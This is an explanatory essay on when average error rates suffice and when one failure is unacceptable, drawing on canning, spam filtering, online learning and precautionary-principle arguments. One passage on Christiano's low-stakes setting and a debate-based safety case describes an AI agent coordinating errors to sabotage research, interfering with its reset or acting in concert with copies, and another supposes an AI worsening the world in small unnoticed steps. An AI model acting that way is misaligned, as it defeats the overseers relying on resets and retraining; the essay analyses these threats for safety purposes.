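# Rare catastrophic errors: when statistical performance is enough and when one failure is too many

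## Error rates, the cost of errors and small regions of input space

Almost any system that handles a large number of cases gets some of them wrong, whether it is a cannery, a spam filter, a cancer screening programme or a self-driving car. For many such systems, a low average error rate is enough. For others, one error of a particular kind does more harm than years of good performance can make up for. The average is then a poor guide, because the cases that could lead to such an error may be too rare to affect it much. This distinction is old in safety engineering, and people who build machine-learning systems (software that learns its behaviour from examples) now face it too. Food regulation has to deal with both sorts of error.

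### Sand in raisins and spores in cans

Raisins pick up sand and grit after harvest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforcement guide *CPG Sec 550.750 Raisins* (2005) sets the threshold for action at an average of 40 milligrams of sand and grit per 100 grams of raisins, over at least ten subsamples. FDA's *Food Defect Levels Handbook* says the agency tolerates some sand because producing food entirely free of harmless natural defects would be economically impractical. The agency sets such levels only for defects that pose no health hazard, and it can act against a harmful product whatever the level.

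An average is a suitable measure for sand because the harm is small and roughly proportional to the amount. A packet with twice the usual grit is about twice as unpleasant, so cleaner packets elsewhere in the lot offset it in the total harm. Ten subsamples also give a fair picture of the lot, since most of the sand is in packets with typical amounts.

*Clostridium botulinum* is a soil bacterium whose spores survive normal cooking. In a sealed can of low-acid food, such as beans or meat, a surviving spore can germinate at room temperature, multiply and produce a nerve toxin. *Physical Treatments to Control Clostridium botulinum Hazards in Food* (Munir, Mtimet and colleagues, 2023) gives an estimated median lethal dose by mouth of 30 nanograms for an adult man, extrapolated from animals. Averaged over a million cans, that dose is only 0.03 trillionths of a gram per can, but if it is all in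 one can, the person who eats the contents could die. *Clostridium spp in foodstuffs* (2005), an opinion by a European Food Safety Authority panel, mentions botulism in someone who only dipped a finger into a suspect food and tasted it.

So canners use heat to try to make each can safe. At 121°C, the number of the most heat-resistant botulinum spores falls tenfold about every quarter of a minute. Three minutes therefore gives twelve tenfold cuts, or a factor of 10¹², which the industry calls a 12-log reduction or "botulinum cook". EFSA's panel illustrates this with a thousand cans that hold a billion spores each, among which a single spore remains after the cook. An expert meeting of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization still counted 121°C for three minutes among the established controls, according to Food Safety News' *Scientists focus on Clostridium at FAO meeting* (2025).

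Real cans hold far fewer than a billion spores. In *Food Safety Objective Approach for Controlling Clostridium botulinum Growth and Toxin Production*, Anderson, Larkin and colleagues (2011) require that the initial level of the hazard, minus all reductions, plus any later growth, not exceed the target, with all terms measured in powers of ten. They cite a deliberately high estimate of 10³ spores per container by the food microbiologist Pflug. A reduction of 12 powers of ten then gives 3 − 12 = −9, or about one surviving spore per billion containers.

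In the United States, the 12-log figure is more an industry practice than a legal requirement. Anderson and colleagues call the belief that the FDA requires it a common misconception. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which regulates canned meat and poultry, proposed a 12-log standard in 2001 but left it out of its final rule, *Elimination of Trichinae Control Regulations and Consolidation of Thermally Processed, Commercially* (2018).

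The heating process is also designed for the worst case rather than the average. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency recommends that canners locate the "cold spot", the slowest-heating point in the retort (the pressure vessel that heats the sealed cans), and set the heating process under the most adverse conditions that could occur in normal production. A retort with an acceptable average temperature would still fail if one corner were too cool. Testing a sample of cans cannot replace a reliable heating process. EFSA's panel advises against testing for the organism because the tests need special laboratories and precautions. If one can in a billion were bad, a sample of ten would almost certainly find nothing.

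In canning, the recommended limits on failure also vary with the harm a failure would cause. As Anderson and colleagues report, Pflug recommended a chance of at most 10⁻⁹ per container that a botulinum spore survives and can grow. He allowed 10⁻⁶ for microbes that merely spoil the food at ordinary temperatures, and 10⁻² under normal storage conditions for heat-loving spoilage microbes, which cause trouble mainly in hot storage. The industry has not adopted these limits and still designs by log reduction. The limits are also not proportional to the harm. The limit for botulism is a thousand times stricter than the one for ordinary spoilage, but botulism is far more than a thousand times as harmful as a spoiled can of beans.

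### The quantities involved

The *input space* is the set of all situations or data that a system could be given, such as every can that might enter a cannery's retort or every photograph that someone might upload to an image classifier. The *input distribution* describes how often each kind of input occurs in a stated setting, since the distribution in a test set can differ a good deal from the one in actual use.

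The *error rate* is the share of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, on which the system is wrong. Accuracy is one minus the error rate. *Expected loss* is the cost of each possible outcome times its probability, summed. Write P(x) for the probability of input x, let e(x) be 1 if the system is wrong on x and 0 if it is right, and let c(x) be the cost of an error there. Then:

error rate = Σ P(x) · e(x)

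expected loss = Σ P(x) · e(x) · c(x)

If every error costs 1 unit, the two formulas give the same number. Anyone who judges a system by accuracy alone is in effect assuming that all errors cost the same.

The assumption is often wrong, as *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) explains. The usual theory of machine learning scores a prediction by comparing it with the right answer, regardless of the input. In real applications, the harm an error does to people can also depend on the input, so an error may be harmful in some parts of the input space and trivial in others. A *critical region* is a small part of the input space where an error would be *catastrophic*, meaning that the harm is so large or so irreversible that later good performance cannot make up for it. For the cannery, the critical region consists of the cans that go into the retort with botulinum spores inside.

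Finally, *exposure* is the number of uses, hours or miles over which a failure could occur. For example, Anderson and colleagues estimate that the US produces around 10¹⁰ packages of low-acid canned food a year.

### A worked example

An imaginary system makes ordinary errors on 1% of its inputs, and each causes 1 unit of harm. It also makes errors in a critical region on one in a million of all its inputs, and each of these causes a million units of harm.

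| Kind of error | How often | Cost of each | Expected loss per input | Share of all errors | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 99.99% | about 1% |
| Critical | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01% | about 99% |

About one in every 10,000 errors is critical, and these errors account for 99% of the expected loss. The system's accuracy is 98.9999%. Without the critical errors it would be 99%, and an ordinary report of results would not show the difference.

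Suppose the developers can make only one improvement. If they halve the ordinary errors, accuracy rises to about 99.5% and the expected loss falls from 1.01 to 1.005. If they remove the critical errors instead, accuracy rises by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, but the expected loss falls to 0.01. A team that chooses the more accurate version will therefore choose the one with about a hundred times the expected loss.

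A system can be dangerous even if it is no worse at the critical inputs than at any others, because errors on those inputs do far more harm. If critical inputs make up one input in 10,000 and the system fails on 1% of them, as it does everywhere else, it makes a critical error on one input in a million. A system that always fails on critical inputs has the same rate of critical errors if those inputs make up one in a million.

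In a test of typical size, say 10,000 inputs drawn from the same distribution, the developers should expect about a hundred ordinary errors and have a 99% chance of seeing no critical error. If they see none, they would estimate the expected loss at about 0.01 per input, roughly a hundredth of the true figure.

### The chance of at least one failure

Expected loss is an average over an unlimited run of inputs. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* points out that a deployed system handles only a finite number of inputs, and people suffer only the losses that occur on those inputs. In the example, the expected loss over a thousand uses is about 1,010 units, but no user loses that amount. A user will very probably lose about 10 units, with about a one in a thousand chance of losing a million.

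For catastrophic errors it is therefore useful to ask how likely it is that one happens at all. Let p be the chance of failure in a single use. The chance that this use goes well is 1 − p. If the uses are independent, the chance that n of them in a row all go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. At least one failure happens in every other case, so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

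If each use independently has a one-in-a-million chance p of failing, the chance of no failure in a million uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 0.37 (very nearly 1/e), and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Failure isn't certain because one failure is only the average, and some sets of a million uses have none while others have two or three. When the number of uses n is small compared with 1/p, the chance of at least one failure is close to np, so ten thousand uses give about 1%. A hundred thousand give 9.5%, and three million give 95%. To keep the chance of any failure in a million uses below 1%, p has to be about one in a hundred million. A per-use rate therefore means little without the number of uses, and for this reason regulators state permitted rates for aircraft or nuclear reactors per hour or per year of operation.

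The canned food figures are a good test of the formula. A survival probability of 10⁻⁹ per container and 10¹⁰ containers a year give ten expected survivors annually and a chance above 99.99% of at least one. Yet Anderson and colleagues know of no outbreak from a properly processed product. One reason is that the calculation uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how many spores a can holds and how well they resist heat. Another is that a surviving spore causes illness only if it grows and makes toxin without swelling the can or producing a smell that puts people off, and someone then eats the food. Pflug estimated that such factors lower the hazard to between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹³ per container, which at 10¹⁰ containers a year gives a chance of between roughly 10% and 0.1% of at least one case annually. Anderson and colleagues advise against counting on this extra margin because it varies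 so much.

They also object to setting the target from total production, because a country that cans more food would then need a stricter process or have to accept more illness, and a small producer might wrongly conclude that it could be lax. They want the same protection for every unit. That seems right for the person who opens the can, whose risk is p however many other cans exist. But a health ministry also has to consider n, because if exposure grows tenfold while p stays the same, it should expect ten times as many cases.

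The formula assumes that failures are independent, but a retort that underheats will underheat its whole load. If failures come only in complete loads of a thousand cans, and the average rate stays at one can in a million, then a million cans make up a thousand loads, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. The chance of any failure drops from 63% to 0.1%, but each failure now produces a thousand bad cans at once. The expected number of bad cans is one in both cases.

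### How costly, and how well known

The example raises two questions about any system: how bad is its worst error, and how well does anyone know the probability of that error?

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) defines safety as reducing both risk, which is the expected value of the cost, and epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt that comes from lack of knowledge. The definition requires reducing epistemic uncertainty only where unwanted outcomes are severe enough to count as harm. Nobody needs to worry much if the estimated average for sand in raisins is off by a factor of two, but the same lack of knowledge about botulism is itself a hazard, and good average performance gives no information about it.

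The harm an error would cause is usually easier to judge than the error rate. ACMSF's *Report on Botulinum Neurotoxin-Producing Clostridia* (2023), by the committee that advises the UK government on the microbiological safety of food, rates foodborne botulism as very low in frequency and high in severity, with little uncertainty about either rating. It also notes that even a suspected failure in commercial processing leads to an immediate product recall.

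Probability is harder to estimate, even for a process that has been used for a century. The 10⁻⁹ figure is an extrapolation. Laboratories measure how fast dense populations of spores die, and the calculation assumes the same rate of decline down to a single spore in a great many cans. Anderson and colleagues ask risk managers to consider whether that step is valid. ACMSF lists further doubts about the models that estimate exposure to the toxin, including a possible link between how well an individual spore resists heat and how readily it germinates afterwards. The calculation also covers only cans that were processed correctly. Most recorded commercial outbreaks came from faulty processing or damaged containers, so the real probability depends largely on how often a cannery makes a mistake, which the death rate of spores doesn't measure.

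In the worked example, if the true rate of ordinary errors were 10% rather than 1%, anyone would notice, but the expected loss would rise only from 1.01 to 1.1. If instead the critical errors occurred on one input in 100,000 rather than one in a million, accuracy would still round to 99%, but the expected loss would be 10.01.

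## When average performance is enough

Much everyday software can be judged by its average performance. A spam filter makes mistakes every week, but most people can leave it on because four things are normally true. No single error does much harm. The harms from separate errors add up, so a good result in one place offsets a bad one elsewhere. The errors do not tend to come all at once. And somebody notices them and corrects the filter before much harm builds up. If any one of these stops being true, the filter may no longer be worth using, even if its error rate stays the same.

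### What a single error costs

In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tested a filter that uses the words in a message to estimate how likely it is to be spam. They mixed 481 spam messages with 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. They treat blocking one legitimate message as being as harmful as letting λ spam messages through.

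The value of λ depends on what happens to a blocked message. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* sets λ at 999 if the filter deletes the message, since most users would find losing real mail unacceptable. It sets λ at 9 if the filter returns the message and asks the sender to use another address, because resending a message is somewhat more trouble than deleting spam by hand. If the recipient doesn't care about the sender's trouble, λ is 1. *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail* also uses 1 for a filter that only flags suspected spam.

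The value of λ also determines how sure the filter should be before it blocks a message. If p is the probability that a message is spam, the expected loss is λ(1 − p) from blocking it and p from letting it through. Blocking has the lower expected loss when p is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.999 for the three values of λ.

The counts below follow from the detection rates that Androutsopoulos and colleagues report. One missed spam message counts as one unit of harm. The last row is for the simplest version of their filter.

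| What happens to a blocked message | λ | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked | Cost with the filter | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned, sender's trouble ignored | 1 | 83 | 2 | 85 | 481 |
| Returned, sender's trouble counted | 9 | 104 | 2 | 122 | 481 |
| Deleted | 999 | 126 | 2 | 2,124 | 481 |

The filter blocks two legitimate messages in every row. With re-sending, it removes most of the nuisance of spam. With deletion, it does over four times as much harm as having no filter, and even one lost message would have made it worse than no filter, because 999 is more than 481. One version, which looked at exactly 300 words, did beat having no filter under deletion, but only because it happened to block no legitimate mail. Androutsopoulos and colleagues doubted that anyone could find that setting reliably in practice and concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted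 what it blocked.

The mathematics of learning also has to limit how much loss a single error can cause. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) assumes from the start that losses are bounded. Otherwise, an opponent who chose the losses could make the first one large and each later one smaller, so the learner could never make up for its first mistake.

### How errors combine, and who notices them

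Two missed spam messages are about twice as annoying as one, but not all losses add up this way. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider decisions that each carry some chance of irreparable harm. As with repeated uses of one system, the chance of avoiding disaster throughout is found by multiplying the chances of avoiding it at each decision. If each decision has a 0.001 chance of disaster, average performance looks excellent, but disaster is almost certain over a million decisions.

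Correlated errors can do more damage than independent errors at the same rate. Imagine an electricity company that emails four reminders before it cuts a customer off. A customer can miss one reminder without harm but will lose power after missing all four. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail, and each error is independent, it will block all four reminders for one customer in a hundred million. But the reminders probably have nearly the same wording, so a filter that blocks one will tend to block the rest. If it always treats the four alike, one customer in a hundred will miss all of them, even though the filter's error rate is still 1%.

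An error can be corrected only if somebody notices it. In his 2026 foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), the computer scientist Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi mentions a spam filter that gets feedback from users only on the mail that reaches the inbox. Such a filter learns quickly about the spam it missed, but it may never learn that it deleted a job offer, because the recipient doesn't know there was one. It could go on making this more harmful kind of error for years while complaints fall.

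### Regret

*Regret* is a standard measure of average performance for systems that keep learning while in use. Suppose a commuter chooses between two bus lines every morning and finds out afterwards how long she would have waited for each. Over a year she waits 50 hours. If she had always taken the line that turned out better over the year, she would have waited 40, so her regret is 10 hours. In general, regret is the total loss from the decisions someone made, minus the total loss from the best single choice in hindsight. Because regret is relative, it can be zero even if the waits for both lines are long.

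A learner does well in this sense if its regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, because the regret per decision then shrinks towards zero. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* proves that a simple method achieves this for a large class of problems. After each decision, the method takes a small step in the direction that would have lowered the latest loss. Over T decisions, its regret is at most 1.5 × G × D × √T, where G limits how steeply the loss can change from one possible decision to another and D is the greatest distance between two possible decisions. The product G × D limits how much worse one decision can be than another in any single round.

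In the worst case, no method can make regret grow more slowly than order √T. Suppose a coin toss decides each day which of two buses is late. Over a million days, the commuter expects to be late on half of them, however they choose. By luck, though, one line will typically have been late on about 400 days fewer than half, so any method has an expected regret of about 400 compared with always taking that line.

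### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend), used regret to define when only average behaviour matters. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

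In the formal version, the system receives a sequence of inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T]. U[t](y) is the expected utility, meaning how well things should turn out overall, if the system gives output y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. The choice of one output can change U by at most ρ. Retraining takes k steps, so the developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it makes decision t + k. The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve, which means the gap is at most some fixed multiple of ρk√T.

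U counts all the later consequences of an output. If a system gives a stranger the password to a bank account, the loss at that step includes whatever the stranger does with the money, even if the system never makes another mistake. A damaging, irreversible action therefore makes ρ large. ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining affects it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition and requires ρk to be small relative to the total value at stake.

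Christiano's argument that retraining can reach this goal begins with a history in which every decision is the aligned one. Replace the first decision with the one the system actually made, and utility falls by at most ρ. Then replace the second, and so on to the end. The result is the actual history, and the total shortfall is the sum of the separate losses:

total shortfall = Σ (U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]))

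where y\*[t] is the output of an aligned system at step t. This sum has the same form as regret. So if developers could score each output by its true effect on U, and trained the system on those scores as it went along, a theorem like the one in the textbook would keep the shortfall within the target. The theorem requires the losses to be convex, a condition that neural networks do not meet.

Suppose a million units of value are at stake over a million decisions. With ρ = 1 and k = 1, and ignoring the constant, the gap is √1,000,000, or 1,000 units. That is 0.001 units per decision, or 0.1% of the total. Over a hundred million decisions, the gap would be 10,000 units, but only 0.0001 units per decision.

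If one decision can lose 1,000 units, the gap grows to a million, which is everything there is to lose. The bound is therefore uninformative once a single decision can destroy a thousandth of the total. If one decision can destroy all of it, ρ is a million and the bound permits a loss of a billion units, a thousand times the total.

In the formula, a retraining delay of 1,000 decisions is as harmful as a ρ of 1,000, but the formula is pessimistic about delay. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that a delay multiplies regret when an opponent may choose the inputs, but only adds to it when the inputs come from a fixed random source. Even with an opponent, the multiplier can be smaller than k if the developers run k copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy has its feedback before its next turn. Each copy makes T/k decisions and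 has a regret of about √(T/k), so the k copies have a total regret of about √(kT). For a delay of 1,000, that is about 32,000 units, or 3% of the value at stake.

### Why retraining can absorb a change in the inputs

The strongest claim in Christiano's argument is that a low-stakes system does not need to be ready in advance for *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Ordinary statistical guarantees assume no such difference, but regret bounds, as Cesa-Bianchi's foreword explains, hold even if an adversary chooses the data.

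Suppose a spam filter handles 1,000 messages a day and gets 1% of them wrong. One morning spammers change their wording, and the error rate jumps to 31%. The developers don't have to guess the new wording beforehand, because users mark the spam that gets through and the developers retrain the filter on those messages every night. If this brings the error rate back to 1% after three days, the change causes 900 extra errors. If spammers do this every hundred days, the long-run error rate is 1.9% instead of 1%.

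Retraining fixes the filter but doesn't undo the 900 errors it has already made. The argument works only because 900 errors of this kind do little harm. It also requires the inputs to stay the same for long enough. If the spammers changed their wording every three days, the filter would always be behind and would get about 31% wrong. Its regret might still be low, because no fixed filter would do well against such spammers either, so it matters what the learner is compared with. Cesa-Bianchi notes that the theory also allows comparison with a sequence of different models at different times, and Christiano's aligned system changes over time in the same way. Christiano expects similar methods to cover that case, and says that comparison with the single best aligned model at the end of training would also be enough for his purpose.

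### Where the argument is weak

A loss is convex if its graph is shaped like a bowl, with no separate hollows where a learner moving downhill could get stuck. A neural network's loss has a much more complicated shape, so the theorem does not apply to it. Christiano accepts this, but replies that failing to find the best possible network handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the right comparison is with the best system that training can find. Anyone who proposes an alignment method already has to explain why an aligned system is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thinks this explanation mostly removes the need for convexity. He adds that the experiments he knows of are consistent with the theory, and that he would change his mind if other experiments contradicted it.

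This makes the bound plausible for neural networks but falls well short of proving it. It also lowers the standard of comparison. A company deciding whether to replace its mail-room staff with a model wants to know how the model compares with the staff. The company can't learn this from a small regret relative to the best learnable model, because the staff may be better than any model it could train.

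A more serious difficulty is that nobody can score outputs by their true utility, because some consequences take years to appear. Christiano therefore settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people know at the time. The score may also be wrong on some inputs. Buhl and colleagues allow for a fraction ε′ of cases in which the system still makes mistakes after successful training, which changes the bound to O(ρk√T + ρε′T). With ρ = 1 and ε′ = 1%, the new term is 10,000 units over a million decisions, ten times the original term. Over a hundred million decisions, it is a million units, against 10,000 for the original term. The average loss never falls below 0.01 per decision, because the system learns the same mistakes in each round of retraining.

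This is also how great harm can build up in a setting where every decision is low-stakes. Christiano raises the problem himself, imagining a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI system could still make that world much worse if people did not understand what the pieces were doing. He answers that the low-stakes assumption was never meant to remove this danger. He wants to separate finding a good training objective from preventing sudden disasters, and slow harm that nobody understands belongs to the first problem. With a good enough objective, each harmful piece would lower the system's score, and retraining would stop it. That seems right, but it means the bound doesn't protect people who can't recognise the harm.

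Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, try to deal with errors of this sort in a hypothetical AI agent that does research in a sealed data centre for, say, twelve hours, sends out a paper, and is then reset. Since they can't tell which errors the training signal misses, they assume the worst about all of them, including that the agent coordinates them to sabotage the research. They then ask how many bad actions sabotage would take. If it takes 50, and the agent makes 1,000 decisions per run with an error rate of 1%, it would make about ten bad decisions in a run, which is far too few. If it coordinated across five runs, it could reach 50, which is why it is reset after each one. They concede that an agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same model might coordinate without any contact. They also say the argument fails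 in high-stakes settings, where retraining would come too late.

### Consumer software that acts on its own errors

The stakes in music recommendation are very low. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* describes a system that predicts whether a listener will like a song, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its loss is the square of the difference between the prediction and the truth. A bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of the listener's time, and the service can detect the error immediately when the listener skips the song.

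Now suppose the service starts to buy non-refundable concert tickets for listeners whenever it predicts they will like a band. The predictions are as accurate as before, and the loss in the training formula still never exceeds 1, but an error now costs the listener the price of a ticket. A bounded training loss is therefore no evidence that ρ is small, because the developers chose the scale of that loss, and it need not reflect how much money an error costs the listener.

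A photo app that looks for duplicates can stop being low-stakes in the same way. If it only suggests pictures to delete, the user catches most of its mistakes. If it moves them to a bin for thirty days, the user or the developer can still undo the mistakes. If it erases them from the phone and the backup, the mistakes are permanent. Suppose a faulty update reaches a million phones overnight and wrongly removes five pictures from each. These errors all have the same cause and happen before the first complaint arrives. The developer can restore the five million pictures the next morning if the app moved them to a bin, but fixing the app won't recover pictures it has erased.

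The harm done by permanent deletion depends on what mail is deleted. A filter that permanently deletes mail can make mistakes every day and do little harm if the address receives only advertising newsletters. But if the filter runs on an address where a hospital sends test results, a single mistake could leave a patient untreated.

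## When a single failure is unacceptable

People who call even a single failure unacceptable can mean three different things. The failure may simply be very harmful. It may end an activity for good, so that no later success can make up for it. Or it may be an act that nobody should commit, whatever the benefit. A rule that works well for one kind of failure can give absurd results for another.

### Large costs, ruin and prohibitions

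An accident at a nuclear power station, for example, could do very great but finite harm. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue for extreme caution about some technologies but accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power. The harm from a meltdown would be far from global, and researchers have studied the risks extensively. A government can therefore multiply the harm by its probability and compare the result with the value of the electricity.

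*Ruin* is a loss that makes it impossible to continue, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune. Taleb and colleagues give the extinction of a species as another example. A species may recover from a hard winter that kills most of its members, but not from one that kills them all. The same event can be ruin for one party and not for another. When the gambler loses everything, he has to stop betting, but the casino continues with its other customers.

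A *prohibition* does not depend on the size of the harm. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit, as Huemer (2010) explains in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. On Anscombe's view, fining an innocent man ten dollars would be wrong even if the fine somehow prevented a reactor accident.

### How small risks of ruin add up

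If the chance of ruin in each period is p, the chance of surviving n independent periods is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula that applies to repeated uses of a system. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of survival is about 90% over a century, about 37% over 1,000 years, and less than 1% over 5,000 years.

Good results elsewhere don't help the person who is ruined. Suppose each of a thousand family restaurants has a 2% chance every year of a fire that closes it for good, and otherwise grows by 10%. An investor with shares in all of them loses about twenty restaurants in the first year, but her money still grows by 7.8%. A family that owns just one has an even chance of losing it within about 34 years. Both face the same odds per restaurant and the same average return, but only the investor gets close to that average in a given year, because the family either gains 10% or loses its restaurant.

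A sensible response to repeated risks of ruin is to limit their total. Someone who wants at most a 1% chance of ruin in a century can accept a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. Taleb and colleagues go further and conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, because whoever accepts a small risk today will have the same reason to accept the next one. That is a good reply to people who call a particular risk small enough to take once, but it supports only a limit on the total. Even in the long run, ruin is certain only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If a yearly risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls by 1% every year, the yearly risks add up to about 0.1, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 90%.

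### The fire insurer

For some kinds of loss, even the expected value is useless. In the online post *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, imagines a fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month. Claims are low in most months, but they reach around $5 million about once a year and around $25 million about once a decade. In general, claims of around N million dollars occur every N^1.5 months. He says the insurer's expected profit is minus infinity. Each month's claims are finite, but very large claims do not become rare fast enough for the average to settle at a finite figure.

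The insurer then starts preventing every sort of fire it has already seen. Within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of fires. Its expected profit is still minus infinity, because the infinite average loss comes from huge fires that haven't happened yet.

The figures in the post do not quite give this result. If claims reach $N million *or more* every N^1.5 months, and never fall below $1 million, they average $3 million a month. Preventing the smallest 95% of monthly totals would cut that average to $1.1 million, and the insurer would go from losing half a million a month to making $1.4 million. Wentworth's mathematical note gives the condition the argument depends on. The probability density (roughly, how likely claims are to be close to a size x) must fall in proportion to 1/xᵏ, with k above 1 and no higher than 2. On this reading, his figures give a k of 2.5, which is too high.

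The argument holds if the tail is slightly heavier. Suppose claims reach $N million or more once every N months, so that k is 2. Then they are between $1 million and $2 million in half of all months, between $2 million and $4 million in a quarter of them, and between $4 million and $8 million in an eighth. Claims in each band are half as likely as those in the band before but twice as large, so each band adds the same amount to the average, about $0.7 million. There is no last band, so the average is infinite. If the insurer prevents every claim below $20 million, it eliminates the claims in 19 months out of 20, but this removes only the first four or so bands. Infinitely many remain, so the average is still infinite.

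Several readers objected that real losses have a limit, since an insurer can't owe more than the sum of its policies. One suggested a cap of $10 billion. In the version with the heavier tail, this cap lowers the average loss to about $10.2 million a month, and preventing the smallest 95% of monthly totals lowers it further, to $7.2 million. The readers are right that the expected loss is finite, and an insurer could in principle charge enough to cover it, but preventing 95% of the monthly totals still reduces it by only about 30%. Another reader pointed out that nobody can establish such a tail by looking at small claims and assuming that the pattern continues. That seems the more serious objection, since the original figures and the heavier tail lead to opposite advice and differ mainly in the predicted frequency of fires that the insurer has hardly ever seen.

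Wentworth accepts that most real losses are capped, with human extinction as the main exception, but he argues that the trouble usually comes from many unrelated rare events, each doing limited damage. By his count, a machine with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a fault, has a trillion places where something could go wrong. (If the order of the six doesn't matter, it has 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to check one at a time.) Suppose a million unrelated faults each affect one use in a billion. Together they affect one use in a thousand. Fixing ten thousand of them would lower the failure rate by 1%.

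One of his readers answered that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that the big technology companies build complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. Wentworth agreed about the companies, but said their software is still full of bugs, and that they would have gone out of business if even one bug in a hundred had killed somebody. The disagreement is partly about how failures are distributed. If a hundred kinds of fault cause 99% of failures, fixing each one as it appears will work well as long as the remaining 1% is tolerable. In a log of past failures, new entries that mostly repeat old faults are some evidence that repairs are catching up, while entries that are almost all new suggest they aren't.

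### The argument for zero probability

Some people conclude that certain errors must have no chance of happening at all. Taleb and colleagues supply the premises for this argument:

1. Some failures would permanently destroy something irreplaceable, such as humanity.
2. The harm of a failure is the damage added up over all the time it lasts, so permanent destruction does infinite harm.
3. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is an infinite expected loss.
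4. The benefits of any action are finite.
5. Nobody should take an action if its expected loss exceeds its expected benefit.

It follows that nobody should take an action that has any chance of causing such a failure. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

The claim that the harm is infinite is doubtful. Humanity will probably not last forever whatever anyone does. If other hazards carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive about another thousand years, so it would lose an enormous but finite amount of time if an error ended it now. Taleb and colleagues reason similarly about individuals when they say that a person who crosses the road risks only a life that was going to end anyway.

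If harms can be infinite, benefits can be too. A system for deflecting asteroids might carry a tiny risk of catastrophe, but it would also make another catastrophe less likely. With infinities on both sides, the calculation has no answer. Taleb and colleagues distrust such interventions because they tend to create new dangers, and prefer to remove the cause of the threat. This is reasonable when the cause is an industry that someone can shut down, but nobody can remove the cause of an asteroid threat.

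If the harm is infinite, multiplying it by a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ gives the same expected loss as multiplying it by one half, so expected loss gives no reason to prefer the safer action. Taleb and colleagues nevertheless write that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is not much of a worry. They also treat some natural risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations every day for three billion years. Both judgements are sensible, but they rely on a very low threshold below which probabilities are ignored, and that threshold doesn't follow from the premises.

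### Prohibitions when nobody is certain

The usual objection to a demand for zero risk is that it would forbid everything, because everything carries some risk. Michael Smith and Frank Jackson developed this objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). As Huemer describes their example, a skier is about to cause several deaths, and the only way to save the victims is to kill him. The example assumes that killing him is absolutely wrong if he doesn't mean to cause the deaths, but nobody can be sure whether he does. The problem is deciding how likely his innocence must be before the prohibition applies.

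If any chance of violating a prohibition is enough to trigger it, the prohibition applies to almost every action. Huemer points out that any action might break a forgotten promise, so an absolute ban on breaking promises would make every action wrong. Similarly, an absolute ban on convicting the innocent would stop a court from convicting anyone, since no evidence is perfect. If the ban applies only when the court is certain that the defendant is innocent, it will almost never apply, and there is little point in having it.

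A threshold between these extremes can lead to inconsistent verdicts. Suppose an action is forbidden, whatever its benefits, if it has more than a 1% chance of harming an innocent person. Two separate actions with a 0.9% chance each are then both allowed if they do enough good. But someone who takes both has about a 1.8% chance of harming an innocent person, which exceeds the limit. Each action is therefore permissible whether or not she takes the other, but taking both is forbidden.

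A decision-maker could apply a risk threshold to all her actions taken together, but this fails when there are many decisions. Huemer imagines courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold. If the threshold is 5%, that is 1 in 20,000, a far stricter standard than any real court could meet. After about a thousand convictions at that level, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person passes 5%, and after a million it is practically 100%. To stay under the limit, judges would have to demand more evidence from each new prosecutor because of earlier convictions in other courts.

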